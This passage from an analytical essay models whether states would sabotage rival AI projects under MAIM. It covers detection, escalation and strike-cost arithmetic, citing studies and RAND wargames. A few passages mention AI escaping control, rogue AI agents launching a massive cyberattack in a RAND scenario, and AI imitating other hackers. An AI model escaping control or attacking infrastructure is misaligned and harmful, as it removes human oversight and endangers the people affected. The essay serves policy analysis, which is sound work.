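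However, the companies published most of this information themselves, so Chinese analysts could have followed the trend without hacking anyone. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that governments would know roughly what was going on. But this openness might not survive a serious threat of sabotage, since a company that expected missile strikes would probably stop publishing its progress. Product releases are already an incomplete guide to that progress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic withheld its powerful Mythos Preview model from release in April. A rival would therefore have had a fairly good idea that automation was advancing but little basis for deciding when to strike.

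### The shrinking time for detection

Detection may also get harder while both sides are keeping an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both pause their work on more capable AI and continue safety research. If the country that is six months behind secretly resumes work, the leader has to find out and respond before the follower catches up.

At first this takes the follower 12 months rather than six, because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader's ideas and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The leader would have 8.6 months to respond to a programme that started one year into the pause, and 5.74 months if it started after two years, even if both countries had kept to the agreement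 until then. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better hardware and algorithms would probably make any deterrence regime temporary, and Gan's model shows one way this could happen.

In the model, monitoring produces proof of cheating at random moments, and does so more often if the countries spend more on monitoring. Monitoring that would catch 32% of secret breakouts at the start would catch about 17% two years later.

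In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter cheating. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats, and an open race is worth 1. A country that catches its rival in time resumes its own programme, which restarts the race. If the chance of this is *d*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*d* on average, which is no better than 2.5 once *d* reaches 0.32. At that level, an attempted breakout would still have a 68% chance of success.

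This seems to contradict the 0.9 threshold in the two-step game, but both come from the same formula. The detection probability that deters a cheat is

(*U* − *R*) / (*U* − *D*),

where *U* is the cheat's payoff if its rival doesn't detect it, *R* is its payoff from restraint and *D* is its payoff if its rival does detect it.

| Case | Undetected (*U*) | Restraint (*R*) | Detected (*D*) | Required *d* |
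|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step game | 45 | 0 | −5 | 0.90 |
| Two-step game, with restraint worth 30 | 45 | 30 | −5 | 0.30 |
| Gan's main example | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| Gan's example, if detection left the cheat with nothing | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.22 |

In the two-step game, a developer that holds back gets nothing, so it will gamble unless its rival is almost certain to notice. In Gan's model, restraint gives each country most of what it could get by cheating, because a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe and saves money. Raising the payoff for restraint from 0 to 30 in the two-step game cuts the required *d* from 0.9 to 0.3. A state with limited intelligence might therefore do better by offering its rival a reward for restraint, such as a share in a joint project, than by spending more on satellites.

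A government might not feel safe detecting 32% of breakouts, though, since its rival may value victory more than the government expected. Catching 90% of breakouts at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring. By Gan's figures, this would cost about three and a half times what each country gains from the agreement, so both would prefer to race.

As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to monitor more intensively to keep *d* at 32%. After 18.9 months, this costs more than the agreement is worth to them, and the agreement ends. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If each country needs two months to restart its programme after catching a cheat, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months.

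The payoffs are invented, and Gan doesn't present the results as forecasts. The model also counts a breakout as a success once the follower overtakes the paused leader. In the same simulation, a leader that restarted on schedule would still be first to reach AI that surpasses the best human scientists, so the follower benefits from its temporary lead only if it can use it quickly.

Gan's model has no sabotage and no false alarms. Adding sabotage would make getting caught worse for a country that cheats, and so reduce the required *d*, as in the last row of the table. But a false alarm would then lead to an attack on a country that had kept its word, whereas without sabotage it could only restart a race.

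### Three inspections or seven

Governments have argued before about how much detection is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the early 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

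Suppose that 20 tremors a year look suspicious and one is a bomb. Three random inspections would find it 15% of the time, and seven would find it 35% of the time. Whether that difference matters depends on how much the other side wants to test and what it would lose if inspectors caught it, neither of which can be determined from seismology. Daley says that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two governments also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

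Some of the uncertainty about detecting nuclear tests was useful to opponents of a test ban. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents made the assumptions most favorable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult this would be. Daley expects a similar fight over limits on AI training, with critics presenting every conceivable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible.

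Test-ban monitoring did improve, and according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), it now includes an international network of about 300 stations that detect acoustic waves and airborne particles from explosions. AI monitors have no equivalent signal to detect. They could check large training runs, which need a lot of chips and electricity, but Daley notes that some models gain new abilities by reasoning for longer, without another training run. Late detection is also less useful than it was for bombs, because news of a forbidden model comes too late to serve as a warning once its owner has trained and copied it.

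Better monitoring can even make an agreement harder to reach. Records that prove a data centre is obeying the rules may also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Under MAIM, a rival could use that information to choose targets. A government that fears this will share less, its rival will become more suspicious and demand more access, and the fear of spying will grow. Daley recommends designing records that reveal as little as possible beyond compliance, and testing them jointly before negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists took two decades to do this for nuclear tests, which is longer than Daley thinks AI monitors have.

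## What a strike would cost once the rival responds

Much of the cost of a strike depends on what the victim does next. The strike cost *c* combines a modest loss that the attacker can expect with a small chance of a disaster, and it helps to write the two parts separately:

*c* = *c*₀ + *w* × *W*.

Here *c*₀ is the direct cost, *w* is the chance that the strike leads to a major war, and *W* is the damage that war would do to the attacker. The direct cost includes lost agents, hacking tools that stop working once the victim has studied them, sanctions, and limited retaliation, such as sabotage of the attacker's own data centres.

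### Why a small chance of war matters so much

Suppose a strike's direct cost is 5, the damage from war is 1,000, and the expected loss from leaving the project alone is still *qL* = 50. If the chance of war is 0.5%, the expected cost *c* is 10 and the strike is worthwhile only if its success probability is above 0.2. If the chance of war is 4%, *c* is 45 and the threshold rises to 0.9. Once the chance of war reaches 4.5%, even a strike that is certain to succeed isn't worthwhile.

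One extra percentage point of war risk raises the required success probability by 0.2, as much as raising the direct cost from 5 to 15 does. The effect is so large because the war would be 20 times as bad as the expected loss the attacker is trying to avoid.

The highest risk of war that an attacker should accept is

(*pqL* − *c*₀) / *W*.

With *p* = 0.8, that is 3.5%. But a government that thought domination by its rival would be as bad as a major war would set *W* equal to *L*, at 100, and accept a risk of up to 35%. So two people who agree about the chance of war may still disagree about whether China would ever bomb an American data centre, because they disagree about how bad domination would be. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

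If a government's analysts think 0.5% and 4% are equally likely to be right, it should use the average, 2.25%, rather than the low estimate. Then *c* is 27.5 and the required success probability is 0.55.

### How sabotage could lead to war

For a strike to start a war, the victim has to notice it, blame the attacker and retaliate, and the exchange then has to get out of hand. Suppose a covert operation has a 50% chance of being noticed, the victim would then blame the right state half the time, and it would retaliate in 40% of those cases. If one retaliation in 20 leads to a major war, the chance of war is

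0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

Nobody can miss a missile strike or seriously doubt who launched it. If the victim retaliates 80% of the time and retaliation still leads to war one time in 20, the chance of war is 4%. In this example, secrecy and the victim's restraint account for the whole difference between the two cases above, one an easy decision and the other a nearly impossible one.

Retaliation may become more likely to lead to war as AI improves. *Against racing to AGI* points out that AI could help a state find its rival's submarines and missile launchers, which would push both sides to keep their nuclear forces on higher alert. Faster military decisions would also leave leaders less time to call each other. If one retaliation in ten led to war, the covert operation would have *c* = 15 and the missile strike would have *c* = 85, which is far too high to justify a strike. A state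 that expects the risk of war to grow has some reason to strike early, while a crisis is still fairly easy to contain.

The victim's response also depends heavily on how it saw its own AI project before the attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that people regard training an AI as normal and legitimate, and launching missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. *Against racing to AGI* adds that deterrence by sabotage works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and repeats a worry from nuclear history that somebody always fails to get the message. A president who had never taken superintelligence seriously would see a strike as an unprovoked attack on an American company.

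### Can a state deter the saboteur?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and find each of them missing or doubtful in the case of AI.

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | Progress comes in small steps |
| Visibility | The victim can see missiles coming | A developer can hide work, and outsiders can misjudge it |
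| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's hackers |
| A response that survives the first attack | Very likely | Unknown |
| A response that works | Very likely | The developer can rebuild or move its training |
| Control over the technology | Weapons don't launch themselves | An AI might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know all this | Few governments think in these terms yet |

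As Hendrycks and Khoja replied, some of these differences matter less because MAIM is a threat to stop a project, not to avenge an attack. A saboteur that plans to strike first doesn't need weapons that can survive a rival's first strike.

But that reply does not address Wildeford and Delaney's strongest objection, that the victim can deter the sabotage. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China believed this threat covered OpenAI's data centres, it might well decide not to attack them.

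Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat to show that a vague red line can deter. The example supports that point, but it weakens the case that China's threat of sabotage is credible, because the American threat deters cyberattacks and MAIM depends on China being willing to launch one. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the American threat covers attacks on critical infrastructure such as the power grid, and that quietly corrupting a training run does much less harm. This is plausible for covert sabotage, but less so for an attack that shuts down tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

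Mazarr objects that there are too many targets to hit without nuclear weapons, an argument he first made in 2025 with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. This objection is also about cost. A state can raise *p* by attacking more sites, but a bigger attack makes war more likely. If only a nuclear attack could destroy enough data centres, *w* would be close to 1 and *c* close to 1,000. A threat to carry out such an attack would be hard to believe, because doing so would be close to suicidal.

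### The hair trigger

The three RAND researchers thought the worst problem was instability. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

A state may strike before it knows whether a rival's project is dangerous if it could lose the chance by waiting. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the project is dangerous. A strike costs 10, and it reduces the expected loss by 40 if the project is dangerous and by nothing if it isn't. Striking now is worth (0.5 × 40) − 10 = 10. If the state could wait a month and find out for certain, it would strike only a dangerous project, which is worth 0.5 × (40 − 10) = 15. So it should wait, unless there is more than a one-in-three chance that it will lose the opportunity to strike in the meantime. In that case, waiting is worth less than 10, and the state should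 strike now despite the 50% chance that the project isn't dangerous.

A state that waits might lose its chance to sabotage the rival's project, because the rival might finish it, move it somewhere safer, or strike first. Each state's fear of being attacked gives it a reason to attack, which justifies the other's fear. A state can make waiting safer by keeping spare copies of its own capabilities or by using sabotage methods that the rival can't easily disable.

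Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, while MAIM would institutionalise first strikes. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, is fairly close to Frelinger and Mueller's strategy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep up in AI, make its society and infrastructure harder to disrupt, and maintain enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike. These measures would lower *p* and raise *c*.

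That would be a poor strategy if a rival were about to gain total dominance, since the threatened state would have promised not to act. Mazarr thinks this situation is unlikely because superintelligence will arrive in a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, and discoveries will take years to turn into weapons or products. Suppose domination, with its loss of 100, comes in 20 steps that each bring the threatened state a loss of 5. A strike with *c* = 10 is then not worthwhile against any single step. This is a good reason to expect no attack, but it isn't very reassuring, because the threatened state may end up dominated anyway.

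Progress in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that the steps will be slow. METR estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. That is compatible with small steps, but a state that takes many small steps quickly can still leave its rivals far behind. Mazarr accepts that states might act on a mistaken belief in a sudden jump, but he thought neither government was thinking this way yet. He also thought Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

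### The danger of war without a strike

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. This can be expressed by adding a term to the formula. Let *w*₀ be the chance of a major war if the state doesn't strike. Only the additional risk belongs in the cost of striking:

*c* = *c*₀ + (*w* − *w*₀) × *W*.

If the chance of war is 4% with a strike and 3% without one, *c* is 15 rather than 45, and the required success probability is 0.3 rather than 0.9. Critics who quote only the 4% overstate the cost, because the strike adds one percentage point to the chance of war.

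But subtracting the background risk is legitimate only if the strike eliminates it. If the developer rebuilds and the race resumes, the attacker has run the 4% risk and still faces roughly the 3%. A strike that only delays a project may therefore add nearly as much risk as the critics say.

The size of the background risk also matters. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that, without cooperative measures, escalation between rational states is "unavoidable". Burdette and Demelash think preventive war is improbable in absolute terms. These claims don't directly contradict each other, because escalation can stop well short of war. But if Burdette and Demelash are right, there is little background risk to subtract, and the strike accounts for most of the total risk. *Against racing to AGI* finds that racing and deterrence both make nuclear escalation more likely, but takes no position on which is worse.

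Part of the disagreement is about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words much better describe an attempt to dominate the world, and that sabotaging such an attempt is self-defence. They expect international norms to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

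A change in norms would lower the direct cost, because other countries would be less likely to sanction the saboteur. It would do less to reduce the risk of war, which depends mainly on how the victim responds. A government that has decided to build superintelligence has probably persuaded itself that the project is defensive, and it is likely to be the last to accept that a rival had the right to sabotage it.

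Hendrycks and Khoja's recommendations offer a better argument for MAIM, since clear communication about what would provoke a strike, and how far the strike would go, should lower *w*, the chance that retaliation leads to war. If *w* fell from one in 20 to one in 50, the missile strike in the earlier example would carry a 1.6% risk of war, and *c* would fall from 45 to 21. But a lower *c* would also make striking more tempting. If the measures made a state three times as likely to launch missiles, the overall risk of war from missile strikes would be slightly higher than before.

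### When the covert options run out

The cost of a strike depends heavily on the methods available. The figures in this table are invented, with *qL* still at 50.

| Method | Direct cost | Chance of major war | Strike cost | Success probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 5 | 0.5% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Overt cyberattack | 5 | 1.5% | 20 | 0.4 |
| Missiles against a few data centres | 5 | 4% | 45 | 0.9 |
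| Attack on hundreds of sites | 50 | 20% | 250 | Never worthwhile |

Suppose the success probabilities of the first three methods are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95. Covert sabotage then improves the attacker's position by 15, an overt cyberattack by 10 and missiles by 2.5, so the attacker chooses covert sabotage.

Now suppose the developer improves its security until both kinds of cyber operation work only 10% of the time. Neither is worthwhile, and missiles become the attacker's best option. The attacker now accepts a 4% chance of war, up from 0.5%, for a benefit of 2.5. If the risk of war from missiles were 5%, *c* would be 55 and the attacker would give up. So better security either makes a strike much more dangerous or removes the threat altogether, and a difference of one percentage point in the risk of war from missiles can determine which.

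*Against racing to AGI* expects frontier projects to become much more secure as governments recognise their value, partly because developers could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix bugs. Better surveillance could also make it harder for insiders to do any damage. The paper warns that a state that could threaten only missile strikes might then act on a false report that its rival was training an unprecedented model at a particular data centre, and risk nuclear war by attacking the site to keep its threat believable.

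The paper notes that the situation becomes unstable if even one relevant adversary lacks covert options, or if cyberattacks still work but can't do enough damage. It cites research showing that even wars involving leading cyber powers have included few highly damaging cyberattacks.

Spying and theft are also among the milder options. A country that can steal its rival's best model can stay close behind without destroying that model. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their models. The substitution argument implies that each improvement in companies' security slightly raises the chance of something worse than theft. Companies should still try to stop thieves, especially as terrorists could steal models too, but it might be sensible for governments to offer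 rivals some other reassurance as security improves, such as inspections or a share of the benefits.

### The leader as the likelier attacker

Burdette and Demelash found that attacks to preserve a monopoly were more likely than attacks to stop a rival from gaining one, and they kept this finding in the revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. MAIM's proponents usually imagine the second kind, in which a state that is behind attacks the leader.

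A state facing domination has more at stake than one that would only lose its lead, but the difference in strike costs could outweigh this. Suppose the laggard has *qL* = 50 and faces a 4% chance of war, so it needs a success probability of 0.9. The leader would lose much less if its rival caught up, say *qL* = 20. But if AGI has given it better cyberweapons and defences, it may be able to strike with only a 0.5% chance of war. Its strike would then cost 10, so it would need a success probability of 0.5, which its better tools would also make easier to reach.

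The example assumes that AGI makes war less likely or less costly for its owner. Fearon's doubts about a perfect missile defence apply here, since a leader that attacked China would still face Chinese nuclear weapons. Attacking a country without them might be safer.

If the leader is the likelier attacker, some of MAIM's recommendations would restrain the laggard and help the leader to dominate. Better sabotage tools are meant to let the laggard restrain the leader, but the leader will usually have the best tools and can use them to stay ahead. An understanding that nobody will fortify data centres would leave the laggard's project exposed to the state with the most to gain from wrecking it.

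### Blaming the wrong state

Covert sabotage keeps *w* low partly because the victim may not know whom to blame. But a victim that can't identify the attacker might still retaliate against somebody.

According to Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, the US government has so far usually identified who was behind a major cyber operation, but has had more trouble proving it in public. Wildeford and Delaney expect attribution to get harder as AI improves, because AI could copy the coding style and habits of another country's hackers, and because an AI might launch an attack with no clear operator behind it.

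*Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise, each with different players in the roles of senior American officials. The players first learned of a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. About a week later in the game, they were told that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. A government that wrongly blamed China on the first day could therefore have committed itself to a confrontation over something China hadn't done. Officials responding to sabotage of an AI project would also have to decide whom to blame, although the exercise didn't cover that case.

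Misattribution also weakens deterrence. Suppose the United States would respond to Chinese sabotage in a way that costs China 40, and would correctly blame China 70% of the time. The threat adds 28 to China's expected cost of striking. But if China also has a 20% chance of being blamed when it does nothing, because of accidents or attacks by others, sabotage raises its chance of punishment by only 50 percentage points, and the threat adds only 20. If the chance of being wrongly blamed were 60%, the threat would add only 4.

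A third country could exploit this anonymity. Russia might sabotage an American project and leave evidence pointing to China, hoping to weaken the United States and start a quarrel between its two rivals. Anonymous sabotage may still deter a developer, but it shifts some of the retaliation from the saboteur to innocent states, which can't avoid it by refraining from sabotage.

### Threatening to retaliate

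*AI Security Priorities*, written by researchers from the security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations, recommends that the United States declare a policy for deterring the theft or sabotage of its AI. The researchers consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government, who ranked such a policy among the top ten priorities in AI security.

The policy would have a detailed internal part, mostly classified, and a short public part that deliberately leaves some things vague. It would commit the United States to responses such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences if someone stole the weights of an American model or attacked AI infrastructure. Currently, private companies own most of the assets, the government has made no clear promise to protect them, and no office is responsible for developing a policy. Gekker and colleagues think an adversary could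 reasonably conclude that the risk of attacking is acceptable.

A threat of punishment raises *c* by the punishment's cost to the attacker multiplied by the chance, in the attacker's view, that it will be carried out. If sanctions would cost China 20 and China thinks there is an 80% chance they will be imposed, the threat adds 16 to *c*. A threat of nuclear war that would cost China 1,000, but that China thinks has only a 1% chance of being carried out, adds 10. In this example, the threat of sanctions deters more and is much safer for the state making it.

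Wildeford and Delaney describe a bolder option, in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its projects and makes their progress hard for rivals to judge. They call this risky, but say it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory and isn't obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. But a commitment to massive retaliation has the same weakness as the threat of a massive strike, because after losing the data centre, an American president would have to decide whether to begin a war that might destroy the United States as well.

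Suppose that, in the earlier game with three outcomes, a successful policy of retaliation raises China's strike cost from 10 to 45. China would then strike only if *p* were above 0.9. American developers would still abandon a project if they expected a strike with *p* above 0.8. The project would therefore go ahead undisturbed if *p* were below 0.9, and nobody would build it if *p* were above 0.9, so there would no longer be a range in which the developer builds and the rival strikes.

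This is a real benefit, since the two states' combined payoff at *p* = 0.5 rises from −20 to −5. But all the gain goes to the developer, whose payoff rises from 15 to 45, while the rival's falls from −35 to −50. At *p* = 0.85, the policy allows a project that the threat of sabotage would have prevented. It should therefore worry someone who mainly fears superintelligence, though someone who mainly fears that states will fight over AI should welcome it. The payoffs also leave out the harm to everyone else if the developer loses control.

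Gekker and colleagues want responses that are proportionate and don't set off an escalation spiral. They also warn that publicly naming AI as a strategic asset could advertise both its value and its vulnerability. Suppose a declaration raised *c* from 10 to 45 but also raised China's estimate of *L* from 100 to 150. With *q* still at 0.5, China would then strike whenever *p* was above 0.6. If its estimate of *L* had stayed at 100, the threshold would have been 0.9.

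The proposal doesn't distinguish between a thief who wants the model and a rival who wants to stop a dangerous project. This is understandable in a paper about security, but MAIM requires the distinction because a country can't both accept that its rivals may sabotage a reckless project and promise to punish all sabotage. It could promise to punish theft and attacks on ordinary AI services without saying how it would respond to other sabotage, though it would be hard to say in advance which projects were reckless.

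### What wargames can measure

Nobody has fought a war over an AI project, so the main evidence about how officials might respond comes from games. In the RAND series that included "Robot Insurgency", 10 to 16 people play the committee that advises the president in a crisis, with a facilitator acting as national security adviser. They discuss a scenario that unfolds over two turns. Each exercise takes two hours, and participants need no preparation.

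In "Two Moonshots", a game that Predd and colleagues ran six times, the players learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company said that it had reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have required skipping the government's normal procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Players who were more worried about the dangers of AI itself preferred to seek an understanding with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantage.

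These results suggest that *w* depends on more than the weapon. People with different beliefs about AI took different levels of risk in response to the same intelligence report, and leaders who skip the usual procedures have fewer chances to catch a mistake. But every participant played an American official, so the exercises can't show how China would respond to a strike, and that response determines most of the strike's cost.

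The tabletop exercises that David Abecassis described had players on both sides, and their frequent sabotage slowed both countries' projects without stopping either. The players evidently thought the consequences were tolerable. They may have been right, but no real cities were at risk, and people who choose to play a game about superintelligence probably want it to be eventful.

RAND's researchers present their exercises as a way to find out which questions matter and what governments should prepare, and they haven't yet looked for trends across large numbers of runs. Even if the games were perfectly realistic, it would take many of them to measure the chance of war. To be 95% confident that a strike carried less than a 4% risk of war, researchers would need to watch at least 74 games with a strike and see no war in any of them. To be equally confident that the risk was below 0.5%, they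 would need about 600.

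## How far the conclusions move when the numbers change

Very few people have estimated how likely states are to deter each other's AI projects with sabotage. Delaney's December 2025 review of the arguments about MAIM does so in three steps, using an example in which the United States is ahead and China is the potential saboteur.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
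2. If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying Delaney's three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 25%. If each estimate is 20 points too high, the answer falls to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8%. If each is 20 points too low, it rises to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 58%. Twenty points is a modest error for a guess about what Chinese leaders would do in a situation nobody has faced. An error of that size in only one estimate would leave the answer between 17% and 34%. But the errors could easily all be in the same direction, for instance if Delaney misjudged how seriously governments will take AI.

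Delaney's 25% covers only cases in which the United States backs down after an attack. The second step already includes a six-month delay, so the figures imply a 42% chance of such a delay, whether or not the United States then backs down. Because that step requires an actual attack, the 25% also leaves out the case in which MAIM works best, where the United States expects sabotage, never races and is never attacked. Delaney mentions this possibility but does not count it in the estimate.

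### Whether the steps are independent

Delaney justifies multiplying the probabilities by saying the steps are "largely independent". The steps don't need to be independent, because each probability already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way, and may estimate each one as if they had learned nothing from the earlier steps.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, governments are alarmed about AI, and the chances of the three steps are 90%, 80% and 80%. In the other, they are complacent, and the chances are 50%, 40% and 40%. The averages match Delaney's figures, but the chance of all three steps happening is halfway between 58% and 8%, or 33%. If China expects to lose its power, that is evidence for the alarmed world, and the later figures should go up. Delaney notes a similar link between the last two steps,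 since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

A reader commenting on Delaney's article estimates 90% for the first step, 95% for the second if the sabotage is low-level, such as hacking, and 70% for the United States backing down, or about 60% overall. For extreme attacks, the reader lowers the second step to 20% and the total to 17%, though those inputs actually multiply to 13%. Much of the gap between the reader's 60% and Delaney's 25% arises because only Delaney requires an attack to cause a six-month delay. Replacing the reader's 95% for the second step with Delaney's 60% would lower the reader's total to 38%.

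The same reader thinks China might sabotage American projects just to keep up, even if it doesn't fear for its sovereignty. If so, mild sabotage doesn't require the first step. Another reader thinks 70% is too high for the first step, because senior party officials may find the idea of superintelligence outlandish, and Chinese technology executives can always assure them that China is only slightly behind.

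Few other estimates have been published, and they address different questions. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, 36 forecasters gave a median of 10% as of October 2024. This could help estimate the background risk of war, but not how much a strike would add to it. *AI Warning Signs*, a play-money market with ten traders, stood at 59% in September 2025 for one state attacking or threatening another explicitly over AI before 2030. A single threat would be enough to resolve the market as yes, so this is weak evidence about strikes. Most specialists don't give percentages. Patell and Guest say only that specialists differ "dramatically" about preventive conflict, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and Burdette's work at the low one.

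### Where the outcome flips

A small change in *p* or *c* changes a product of probabilities only slightly, but it can reverse a government's choice. The next table uses the two-step game from earlier, in which the rival strikes if *p* × 50 is greater than *c*, and a developer that expects a strike builds only if *p* is below 0.8. "Race" means the developer builds and the rival doesn't attack, "strike" means the developer builds and the rival attacks, and "deterred" means the developer doesn't build.

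| Success probability | *c* = 2 | *c* = 10 | *c* = 20 | *c* = 40 | *c* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Strike | Race | Race | Race | Race |
| 0.3 | Strike | Strike | Race | Race | Race |
| 0.5 | Strike | Strike | Strike | Race | Race |
| 0.7 | Strike | Strike | Strike | Race | Race |
| 0.9 | Deterred | Deterred | Deterred | Deterred | Race |

Some large disagreements about *p* or *c* do not change the model's prediction. When *p* is 0.9, a strike that costs 40 deters the developer just as well as one that costs 2. Analysts who put *p* at 0.3 and 0.7 should both predict an attack if *c* is 10.

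Other disagreements change the outcome even when they are small. With *c* = 10, raising *p* from 0.79 to 0.81 prevents an attack. Between the boundaries at *p* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.8, a higher *p* only shifts losses from the rival to the developer and leaves their combined payoff unchanged.

The boundary at 0.8 depends on how much the developer values success. If it valued success at 250 instead of 100, it would risk a strike until *p* reached 0.92, and the outcome in all four "deterred" cells would change to a strike.

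### How the assumed stakes can settle the argument

So far, the rival's loss if the project succeeded has been *L* = 100. If the rival would instead lose 1,000, as much as in the major war of the previous section, its expected loss from doing nothing would be 500.

With the lower stakes, the cost of a strike was decisive, since a strike costing 10 required a success probability of 0.2 and one costing 45 required 0.9. With the higher stakes, those probabilities fall to 0.02 and 0.09. The number of cells with unopposed racing drops from 12 to 1, and the number with strikes rises from 9 to 19. If the developer also values success at 1,000, it gives up only when *p* is above 0.98, and 24 of the 25 cells are strikes. Assuming stakes this high nearly settles whether a strike occurs, whatever it would cost.

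High stakes can justify a limited strike with a low chance of success, but not an attack that is as likely as not to start a general war. According to RAND's analysis of preventive attack, quoted in Import AI, leaders who fear destruction might "roll the iron dice" if they also believe they can avoid a general war that would bring the same fate. An attack with a 50% chance of causing that war would have an expected loss of at least 500, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even with *L* = 1,000.

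Two arguments bear on whether 1,000 is a reasonable figure. Aarne and Petrie warn that their model is too simple in treating domination by a rival as no better than nuclear war, and they think a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a nuclear-armed state could respond to coercive threats over its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war, so AGI would give its owner little leverage over China or the United States.

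Delaney adds that even a dominant United States might not find it worthwhile to crush China, especially if some Chinese warheads had survived. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that superintelligence could overcome their nuclear deterrent, and a 50% chance that the United States would use it against them if it could. The expected cost of domination would then fall from 1,000 to 250, and a strike with *c* = 45 would need a success probability of 0.36.

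Because *L* depends on what leaders believe, talk about AI can change it. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI. He concedes that the American government has less influence here than companies and individuals who attract investment by overselling that potential.

### When a strike only buys time

So far, a successful strike has ended the matter. Now suppose that each success only postpones the project, and that the attacker needs *n* successes in a row to stop it for good. Each attempt costs *c*, a failure ends the campaign, and the attacker places no value on delay itself. The campaign is worth

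*pⁿ* × *qL* − *c* × (1 + *p* + … + *pⁿ*⁻¹),

because the attacker pays for the second strike only if the first one works, and so on.

With *p* = 0.8, *c* = 10 and *qL* = 50, the campaign is worth 30 if one success is enough, 14 if it takes two, 1.2 if it takes three and −9 if it takes four. So a strike that looks very attractive on its own may not be worth launching if several more must also succeed.

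A government may also attack because it expects one success to be enough, then learn that it needs three more. Continuing is worth 1.2 at that point, so it carries on, although it would never have started if it had known that it needed four successes.

The next table gives the longest campaign worth starting when one assumption changes.

| Change | Most successes worth attempting |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
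| *c* is 5 instead of 10 | 4 |
| *p* is 0.9 instead of 0.8 | 3 |
| The attacker can try again after a failure | 3, with 4 breaking even |
| *L* is 1,000 instead of 100 | 10 |
| Each success brings a delay worth 12.5 | No limit |

Raising the probability of success or allowing a second attempt changes the conclusions surprisingly little. The value of delay matters most, because if the delay from each successful strike is worth 12.5, a strike's expected benefit equals its cost (0.8 × 12.5 = 10). Delay could easily be worth that much to a state that would use the time to overtake its rival. It probably isn't worth that much to a state that fears superintelligence no matter who builds it, unless someone uses the time to make AI safer or negotiate a halt.

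Delay weakens deterrence even more than it weakens the case for attacking. The developer in the game gives up above *p* = 0.8 only because a successful strike leaves it with nothing. If a strike were certain to work but destroyed only half the project's value, the developer would still expect 25 − 10 = 15 and would go ahead. Even a strike that was certain to work would have to destroy more than 80% of the project's value to deter it. A long delay might do that in a close race, where arriving second is worth little, but probably not when the developer is years ahead.

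### Why success and cost move together

The first table varies *p* and *c* separately, but an attacker has to choose among real methods. The bottom-left cell, a strike with *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 2, may not match any of them.

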